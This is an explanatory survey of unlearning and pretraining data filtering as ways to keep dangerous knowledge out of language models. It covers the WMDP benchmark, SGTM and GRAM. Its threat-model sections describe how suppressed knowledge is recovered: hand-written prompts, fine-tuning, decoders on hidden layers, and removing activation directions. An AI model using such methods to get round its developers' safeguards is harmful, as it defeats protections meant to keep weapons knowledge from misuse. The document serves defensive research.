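# Absence, inaccessibility and non-use: three ways to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models

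## What absence, inaccessibility and non-use mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The network passes each prompt through a stack of layers, and the intermediate values it computes are its activations. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach it to answer questions or to decline some of them. Neither stage stores a fact in a known place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many parameters that unrelated facts share, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb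 others.

Some of what a model learns in training could help a person make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A developer who wants to prevent that can aim for three different conditions. *Absence* means that the model's weights carry no information about the target knowledge beyond what follows from the knowledge the model keeps. *Inaccessibility* means that the information is somewhere in the model, but a stated class of downstream computations cannot read it from the model's internal representations (its activations). *Non-use* means that the model can draw on the knowledge but has been trained not to. A user who asks a question and gets no answer cannot tell which condition is responsible, but the conditions differ in what happens when somebody tries to recover the answer.

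### One fact, three silent models

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a harmless question to work out what removing a fact would involve: was the World Health Organization (WHO) founded in 1948 or 1949? Three hypothetical models all fail to give the correct answer, 1948.

Before pretraining the first model, its developer used data filtering to remove every passage that reveals the year the WHO was founded. The model has still learned that the WHO is a United Nations agency and that the UN dates from the end of the Second World War. It can therefore narrow the year to the late 1940s, but it chooses between 1948 and 1949 no better than chance. Rephrasing the question doesn't help. Someone has to supply the year by typing it into the prompt, fine-tuning the model on a text that contains it, or connecting the model to a search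 engine.

The year appeared many times in the second model's pretraining data. Its developer then fine-tuned the model so that any prompt about the founding of an international body produces scrambled activations halfway through the network. The later layers can't decode these activations, so the model outputs a random year. An attacker can recover 1948 by repairing the connection between the stored year and the output, for example by training a new decoder on the scrambled activations or by fine-tuning the model on the founding years of other bodies until the scrambling stops. The attacker doesn't need to know the answer to use either method.

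The third model has the year in its weights, and its later layers can read it, but fine-tuning has taught the model to reply that it cannot discuss the WHO's history. A change of wording may be enough to make it give the year, such as a request to correct the mistakes in a timeline, or the same question in Swahili. A little fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers may also work, even if none of them mentions the WHO.

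An attack has recovered a hidden fact or ability only if the model's outputs are correct across different inputs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trains a network to stop reporting one attribute of its inputs, using a network simple enough that each contribution to its output can be measured. Making that output rise again is not enough to show recovery, because the output must also distinguish inputs that contain the attribute from inputs that do not. By the same standard, an attacker who makes a model answer "1948" to every question about dates has recovered nothing, while one whose method yields 1948 for the founding of the WHO and the right years for other organizations has found information that was in the model all along.

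### Absence as zero information

Deeb and Roger give absence a formal definition. They treat the answer Y as a random variable: in one possible world the documents on the web put the WHO's founding in 1948, in another they put it in 1949, and everything else is the same. The weights after training, θ, depend on Y and also on chance, since training involves random choices. Let U be an unlearning procedure, meaning one that changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows the target knowledge. The edited weights are U(θ), and U has fully removed the fact if and only if

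I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If the year Y has two equally likely answers, the uncertainty about it is one bit, and weights that reveal the year have one bit of mutual information with Y. If the mutual information is zero, someone who inspected every weight with unlimited skill and computing power would still have only an even chance of guessing the year. Any differences in the weights between the two worlds would be accidental and unrelated to the year.

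The definition is strong because it doesn't refer to any particular attack. Prompting a model, reading its activations and fine-tuning it on unrelated text are all computations on the weights, and no computation can extract information that its inputs lack. Absence therefore holds against methods nobody has invented yet. However, nobody can compute the quantity for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly with a retraining test.

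Deeb and Roger also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Any model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out the Middle Ages as its founding date, so the fact that it was founded in the twentieth century can never be absent in their sense while the model keeps the rest of history. The definition of absence therefore makes an exception for what follows from retained knowledge. This exception hardly matters for isolated dates, but it matters a great deal for a dangerous skill, because a model with a good grasp of ordinary virology may reason part of the way to a procedure it never read. Deeb and Roger say that their approach does not cover capabilities such as coding, which are hard to split into independent facts.

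### The older standard: equivalence to retraining

Research on unlearning began with requests to delete data, so it uses a different test. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, divide a training set D into a *forget set* F, the records somebody wants deleted, and a *retain set* R, the rest. They call unlearning exact if the edited model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on R, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that the exact definition compares distributions over weights, so agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish exact unlearning.

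The standards diverge when a fact appears in both F and R. Suppose F consists of the WHO's own web pages, while encyclopaedias and newspapers stay in R. A model retrained on R learns the year from them, so a perfectly unlearned model still answers 1948. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence because the influence of the deleted pages is gone and the model may use what it learned from permitted data. For a developer worried about weapons, the same outcome is a failure. Conversely, a procedure that erased the year along with the rest of twentieth-century history would satisfy the zero-information definition but leave a model quite unlike the retrained one.

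Retraining equivalence guarantees absence when F contains every document whose wording depends on the year, because R is then identical in the 1948 world and the 1949 world. A model trained on R cannot depend on the year, and neither can an edited model with the same distribution. A filtered reference model, trained from scratch without the target data, can therefore serve as a standard for absence.

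Which tests are relevant depends on the standard chosen. Privacy researchers often run membership inference attacks, which try to establish whether the training data included a particular document. Deeb and Roger reject these as a test for misuse, where what matters is whether the model contains the fact, not which document it came from. For skills, though, retraining equivalence can require more than removing facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission. If those examples made the model better at mathematics in general, and a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, then proper unlearning must remove the improvement, not just block answers to the original problems.

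Safety researchers rarely have a complete list of records to delete. Xu and colleagues point out that facts and capabilities may derive from unknown documents, and that a convenient forget set can miss some of them. Safety researchers therefore use the terms more loosely. Their forget set is the data or questions on which performance should fall, and their retain set is those on which it should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used biology papers from PubMed as a forget set and general Wikipedia text as a retain set. Its method kept college-level biology largely intact but badly damaged introductory virology, which the researchers wanted to preserve. Training on Wikipedia text did too little to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

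### Inaccessibility depends on the reader

To call information unreadable is to make a claim about readers, and the claim has no content until someone names them. One reader is always present: the model's own later layers, which turn activations into words. Researchers add others in the form of probes, small predictors that they train to read a fact or concept from the activations. The simplest are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. (A formal version of the idea, guardedness, belongs with the methods that aim at it.)

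Whether knowledge counts as inaccessible depends on the tool used to extract it, as tests of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) show. RMU pushes a model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of RMU models to answer four-choice questions. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not merely hide the information superficially. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a stronger tool, a decoder trained at each layer to generate free text from the activations. They trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest, and it recovered substantial content from RMU models and from models treated with other methods.

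In one example, a news article says that Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party in 2005. When asked for the year after unlearning, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, depending on the method used. In all three cases, a decoder attached to layer 28, a few layers before the output, produced 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that such a gap is possible. At the end of the network, a matrix W converts the last hidden state into one score per word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving the hidden state in some direction v adds nearly the same amount to every score, the output barely changes, however much information lies along v. Let ε measure how far these added amounts are from equal, let μ be the average position along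 v for each value of the secret, and let τ² be the variance of the noise around it. Then the output reveals at most ε²·Var(μ) about the secret, while the hidden state holds at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ spreads. Only the first bound depends on W, so the output can reveal almost nothing about the secret even when the information in the hidden state is unchanged.

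The theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the prompt and the secret. For a two-valued secret, such as 1948 or 1949, the lower bound drops to zero and gives no information, although the geometry is the same. The theorem shows that a model can retain a secret without outputting it. Only the decoder experiments can establish that existing methods leave models in this state.

A reader can also be too strong to give a fair test of inaccessibility. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of the unlearning literature, discusses attacks that optimise a model's numerical input directly instead of choosing words. One group found that these attacks can make a model produce statements it never learned, because the optimisation can itself supply the answer. A fair test needs a reader that learns how to extract information from the model without learning the fact being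 tested.

### Non-use as behaviour over a range of prompts

A claim of non-use describes what a model does, so it always applies to a particular range of questions, languages and conversation lengths, even if nobody states that range. The third WHO model may decline every direct question in English and still give the year in a quiz. Ren and colleagues describe experiments on models that had undergone gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training signal so that the correct answer becomes less likely. These models typically answered the full question wrongly but could still produce the right answer when given only part of it.

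Refusal is the most familiar form of non-use, but a model can also feign ignorance or give a false answer. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish such cases from real removal by measuring the model's uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact should be as uncertain about it as a model trained without it. A model that has learned distracting falsehoods on top of the truth spreads probability over a few specific answers, including the true one. Such a model might answer 1951 when asked when the WHO began, but would probably say yes if asked whether it was 1948, the correct year.

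Sun and colleagues also count refusal as a sign that removal has worked, but it is a weak one. The third WHO model refuses even though the year is fully intact in its weights, and Xu and colleagues point out that refusal alone does not establish removal. Uncertainty is better evidence, unless the method trains the model to spread its answers evenly, as the one Sun and colleagues propose does. An even spread then shows that the training worked, but not what the weights still hold.

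### How published schemes draw the lines

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for work on all three aims. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for retraining equivalence and list five other things it is used to describe: lowering the likelihood of certain outputs, obfuscating internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, and controlling the system at the time of use with filters or special prompts. They point out that "forget how to make bombs" requires a decision about how much chemistry to remove, which has to be set by a policy because it can't be specified by a list of documents. They also object that when researchers promise deletion but measure only whether the model stops producing the information, readers cannot tell what the method achieved. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use had a qualifier that made its guarantee explicit.

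Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention. Removal-intended methods try to eliminate the knowledge from the weights, while suppression-intended methods try to control the output and accept that the knowledge may remain. A method's intention doesn't reliably predict its result. Models treated with gradient ascent, their main example of a removal-intended method, can still distinguish forget-set questions from questions on similar material that they were never trained on. The forbidden topic seems to trigger responses that imitate ignorance.

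Shankar and colleagues rank unlearning outcomes by depth. Under behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the content in response to standard prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the content's trace inside the network, but partial recovery is still possible. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, the data it is meant to forget. None of the method families they review achieves this.

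The division into absence, inaccessibility and non-use is a synthesis of these schemes, and the match is only approximate.

| Aim | Yoon and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Machine unlearning (nearest match) | Removal-intended | True forgetting |
| Inaccessibility | Internal representation obfuscation | Suppression-intended, acting on hidden representations | Representation-level attenuation |
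| Non-use | Likelihood suppression, refusal, control at time of use | Suppression-intended, acting through fine-tuning, inputs or outputs | Behavioural suppression |

These definitions differ from earlier ones in two ways. Absence here concerns information about a subject, whichever documents it came from, whereas Yoon and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues define their strongest categories by retraining. Inaccessibility specifies who cannot get at the information, whereas "attenuation" suggests a single scale from strong to weak. RMU shows why the labels need this precision. Li and colleagues introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, but acknowledged that it perhaps obfuscates more than it unlearns. Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression, and Yoon and colleagues classify it as obfuscation.

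### WMDP and what it leaves unmeasured

Much of the evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released together with RMU. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of real weapons knowledge, because publishing the knowledge itself would defeat the benchmark's purpose. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent.

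To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is evidence that the proxy works for biology, but it comes from one small model.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. That is a fair inference unless someone has tampered with the model. A model whose developer has trained it to score lower can miss every question for reasons that have little to do with what its weights contain. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that, to lower the score, a method only has to change how the model ranks a few answer letters at a single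 position in the output.

WMDP's scoring counts whichever of the four letters the model rates highest as its answer and gives no credit for declining, so a model that refuses in words may still score well. WMDP can therefore miss non-use entirely, and it also cannot distinguish inaccessibility from absence. Deeb and Roger had to filter the questions before using them, because some depend on the same piece of information and others test skills instead of facts.

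### Three kinds of adversary

How much protection each condition gives depends on what an attacker can do to the model. The most limited attacker can only send prompts and read replies through a website or programming interface, and may also see the output probabilities. This attacker can still keep rephrasing prompts and automate the search for ones that work. Deeb and Roger note that RMU resisted many automated attacks of this kind but failed against prompts that people wrote by hand.

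A second attacker can fine-tune the model through a service. The attacker uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the attacker uses the resulting model without receiving its weights. What the attacker can achieve depends partly on whether the provider applies unlearning before or after this training. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, arguing that a provider can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the customised model.

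The third attacker has the weights, either because the developer published them, as with an open-weight model, or because someone stole them. No provider can screen the training data or restore a safeguard. This attacker can fine-tune the model, attach decoders to any layer and alter activations while the model runs. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment that removed certain directions from an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights. The model's WMDP biology accuracy was then 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address relearning in open-weight models.

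Shankar and colleagues classify attackers as black-box, grey-box or white-box, as the security field does. Their grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture or which unlearning procedure its developer applied, so this class does not correspond to customers of a fine-tuning service. They conclude that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting because its attackers include people with full access. By contrast, Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough where a model only has to avoid revealing the knowledge under expected conditions of use. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, but they prefer removal as the target because robustness to clever prompting is difficult to measure and developers tend to overestimate it.

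## The case for never letting the model learn it

The case for absence usually begins with the difficulty of removing a capability later. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training mostly makes them usable. A developer who lets a model learn virology and later wants to remove it must cut out knowledge that has spread through the network, and attackers can try to recover whatever remains. Rathi and Radford call this a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that its refusal training and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs leave the knowledge in the model.

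The alternative is to keep the subject out of the training data, since nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. Perfect filtering would achieve absence in the zero-information sense, but a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to decide which text counts as dangerous mostly by machine and with little compute per document. The quality of those decisions determines how close a model comes to absence and how much harmless knowledge it loses.

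### Dropping whole documents

The simplest way to handle a dangerous document is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark covers. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in the benchmark's biology forget set. The resulting list has about 6,000 terms, according to a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that released the models. Documents that contain fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set, so a text search is enough to clear 91.58 per cent of pretraining documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material, and the filter drops those above a threshold. Running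 the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the language model itself.

O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. The final phase of training, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructions and specialist text. Their strong filter used only the keyword list and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final one. A weaker filter applied the same rule in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used the classifier, which cleared almost half of the documents the keyword list had caught. The strong filter therefore discarded a good deal of harmless text, which O'Brien and colleagues accepted to miss as little as possible.

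A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For one they discarded the questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions they scored below the unfiltered model, but above models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that aims at inaccessibility. On tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss from filtering.

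The unfiltered model was modest. It answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it, and they did not fine-tune any of the models to follow instructions. Their results are good evidence that a model of this size doesn't learn the material from other documents once the obvious ones are removed, but weaker evidence about a far larger model, which may infer more from the biology left in its training data.

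Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect in experiments at Anthropic. They compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest searched for listed names, and the most expensive prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a description of what counts as harmful. They had no labelled documents, so they generated synthetic ones. They scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags) and has a maximum of 1. Sonnet reached 0.96 but would have cost too much to run over a whole corpus. They chose a much smaller fine-tuned model, which reached 0.94.

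The filter lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. Since guessing yields 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. The score can't show whether the remaining two thirds came from documents the filter missed, inference from ordinary science, or the kind of test-taking tricks that O'Brien and colleagues took care to exclude.

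Chen and colleagues also got a surprising result, which suggests that a classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters real data. The prompted Sonnet classifier had done best on the synthetic documents, but when they added it as a second step, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's accuracy on weapons questions. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

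Filtering also works better for some targets than others. Two groups that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on inclination. A technical fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small number of documents. Producing an insult or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can still do either after the worst examples are removed. This explanation is speculation, though it fits the results so far. If it is right, the case for filtering applies only to facts and technical skills.

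### Masking individual tokens

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, though often only part of it covers the filtered subject. One web page in Rathi and Radford's data describes a hydroponic farm and mentions in passing that sterile growing conditions keep out *E. coli* and salmonella. A filter aimed at medicine must either keep the medical remark or remove the description of the farm along with it. Models do learn something from such short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents with an occasional French phrase, yet its developers found that they could get it to produce basic French.

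Rathi and Radford therefore filter tokens instead of documents. Their models were too small to test truly dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in, aiming to keep the model from learning it while still letting it learn biology. They tried two methods. In *loss masking*, the model still reads a medical token as context for what comes after, but its failure to predict that token has no effect on the weights. *Removal* also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from the words around them. Removal avoids that risk but leaves holes in the text.

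The hard part is labelling billions of tokens. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and 600 remained after they discarded those with unreliable descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this step until nothing changed. Adding neighbours catches all of "insert the catheter", where a keyword search would catch only "catheter".

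This procedure takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier uses two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on both sides of a term like "virus" can determine whether it belongs to medicine or computer security. On web text, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.894.

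To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford varied the share of all tokens each one filtered out from 3 to 50 per cent, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at every setting. They then measured each model's loss on medical and biological text. Loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, so a higher loss means worse prediction. For any given increase in loss on medical text, the token filter caused a smaller increase in loss on biological text.

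They also trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. Matching the largest model trained with token removal would take less than one seven-thousandth of the computation that model had used. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps were smaller in smaller models. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. They could still produce medical words but almost always misused them, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filter had no visible effect on performance in general science and the humanities, but performance in biology fell slightly.

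*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also found that filtering works better in larger models, and it suggests an explanation. A small model improves on medical text mainly by learning how English works, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned this, so its further gains on medical text come increasingly from learning medicine, and a filtered model misses those gains. The comparison is with an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger filtered models still predict medical text better than smaller filtered ones, but they improve more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widens.

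A model that never learned a subject might fail to recognise requests about it, and so fail to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. That would also explain why their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar. This would be a problem for a developer who wanted different rules for two forbidden subjects.

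### What mislabelled text does

The obvious objection is that some labels will be wrong. The model will learn from any harmful document the filter misses, and larger models need fewer examples to learn something. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite research on data poisoning, which found that the number of harmful documents an attacker must plant in a training set stays roughly constant as models grow. If missed documents have the same effect as planted ones, a classifier must become more accurate with every larger model to provide the same protection. Catching more harmful documents also means catching more harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier has a precision of only 44 per cent when it catches 98 per cent of its targets.

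Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by randomly flipping some of their own classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less and less. They propose filtering more than seems necessary. With the threshold set very low, even a poor classifier removes nearly all of the medical text along with some of the rest, and a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, this makes the model somewhat worse in all areas.

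Working with tokens also had a practical advantage. When a large classifier was trained on labels from a much smaller, less accurate one, the token-level version overcame their errors, while the document-level version ended up worse than the classifier that produced its labels.

### Learning the subject in a place that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues respond to bad labels differently. They let the model train on the dangerous text but control where the knowledge goes, which is called knowledge localisation. The method relies on the two passes that training makes for each batch of text. In the forward pass, the network makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss. If the software cancels the gradient for some parameters, the batch leaves them unchanged.

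Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as *gradient routing*, which cancels the gradients of activations in certain layers whenever the model trains on the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues found two faults with it. The backward pass runs from the output to the input, so blocking it at one point also distorts the updates of every parameter between that point and the input. Some of the weights that are supposed to stay clean also still learn from the unwanted text. Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), instead cancels the gradients of the parameters in every layer.

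SGTM sets aside a small part of each layer as forget parameters and treats all other parameters as retain parameters. In the larger of the two experiments, the forget parameters in each layer belonged to one of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The label on each batch of training data determines which parameters that batch can update.

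| Text in the batch | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network active | Updated | Left unchanged |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network active | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled as harmless | Forget parameters set to zero | Left unchanged | Updated |

The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without the forget parameters, which the developer permanently sets to zero after training. The full network did learn the subject, so the claim that the knowledge is absent applies only to the parameters that remain.

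SGTM differs most from a filter in how it handles unlabelled text. If a classifier overlooks some documents on the unwanted subject, they may update the whole network, as in ordinary training. By then, however, the labelled documents have specialised the forget parameters in that subject, so the model mostly uses those parameters to process the overlooked documents too. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. Shilov and colleagues confirmed it by feeding a trained model unlabelled text on both the unwanted subject and other subjects, then comparing gradient sizes. Text on the unwanted subject produced relatively larger updates in the forget parameters than in the rest.

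To put a number on it, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They define leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model equally much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw).

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed below 0.02 even with 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

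Biology is harder to isolate than Spanish, which shares little vocabulary with English. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic labels, including any errors in them. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which drops the biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and the environment. The results below are compute penalties. A penalty of 95 per cent means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 5 per cent of the computation.

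| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because Shilov and colleagues used the same amount of computation for every method, so the filtered models trained on more general text in place of the removed biology. SGTM's main drawback is its penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues report as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another.

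In principle, these results answer the objection about labels. If a classifier catches everything, filtering takes less compute and removes the knowledge just as well, but in Shilov and colleagues' simulations SGTM removed more of it at almost every realistic error rate. The results don't show that absorption works for a rare and dangerous subject in a large model. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than weapons knowledge has on the web. The models were also too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so all of the evidence comes from measurements of loss.

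### Modules that can be switched on again

Unlike filtering, localisation gives developers a choice after training. A developer could keep one copy of the model with the forget parameters in place for vetted researchers and release another without them. Standard SGTM is poorly suited to this because its small set of forget parameters learns the subject badly. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology. Shilov and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent by loosening the masking and adding more forget parameters, and the penalty after deletion was still 88 per cent.

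Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. GRAM adds several small modules to the feed-forward part of every layer, one for each sensitive subject, next to a large core that is always active. When a batch contains virology, the core and the virology module are both active in the forward pass, and the virology module always learns from the batch. When a batch contains general text, the core learns from it. A randomly chosen module is also active in a fraction of these general batches, so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run with four modules produces sixteen versions of the model.

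Anthropic describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text, but in the experiments that text sometimes updated them too. Roland and colleagues control how often this can happen with a setting they call auxiliary spread, which they set to one half in their main experiment. A higher value makes the model better at the sensitive subject when the module is on, but also leaves it with more knowledge of the subject when the module is off. GRAM with this setting therefore doesn't guarantee absence in the zero-information sense, because the general-purpose weights have learned directly from some of the virology text, and how much they retain has to be measured.

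Roland and colleagues' measure is the *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary baseline model B on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls from step to step. For a subject D, let L(s) be the baseline's loss after s steps. The inverse L⁻¹ then gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss. If ℓ(M, D) is the final loss of the model M on that subject, then

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D)).

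In their first experiment, the subjects were topics of children's stories. With its module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the GRAM model had a ratio of 0.99 on those stories. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, this means the GRAM model predicted them as well as the baseline had at step 9,900. The module for stories about deadlines was off, and the model's ratio on those stories was only 0.61, which matches the baseline at step 6,100. A separate model that had never seen the deadline stories got 0.65.

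The ideal ratio for a forgotten subject is 0, but on children's stories even a properly filtered model's ratio is far above 0, because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English. The comparison with filtering is therefore more informative than the ratio itself. These ratios also can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000, which they calculated from a series of fully trained models of different sizes rather than from the course of a single run.

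The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM came close to filtering in both what it kept and what it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five. It also performed better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the data and let the unlabelled text update the core and every module. The ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless. Like Shilov and colleagues, they attribute the advantage to absorption.

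A simpler method did about as well when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The frozen model was never trained on the sensitive text, so this is ordinary filtering, with the adapters supplying the missing knowledge. GRAM was better when several subjects had to be available at once. Its performance held steady with all four modules on, whereas the adapters interfered with one another.

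Both methods' results stayed close to those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues could do only one run at each of the two largest sizes. In the larger models, the ratio on forgotten subjects fell while general performance held up. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models, and it says some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, even with better routing.

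### Training against the subject

A filtered model's behaviour on the missing subject depends on the rest of its training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to move filtered models further from dangerous knowledge by teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology documents with false content, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

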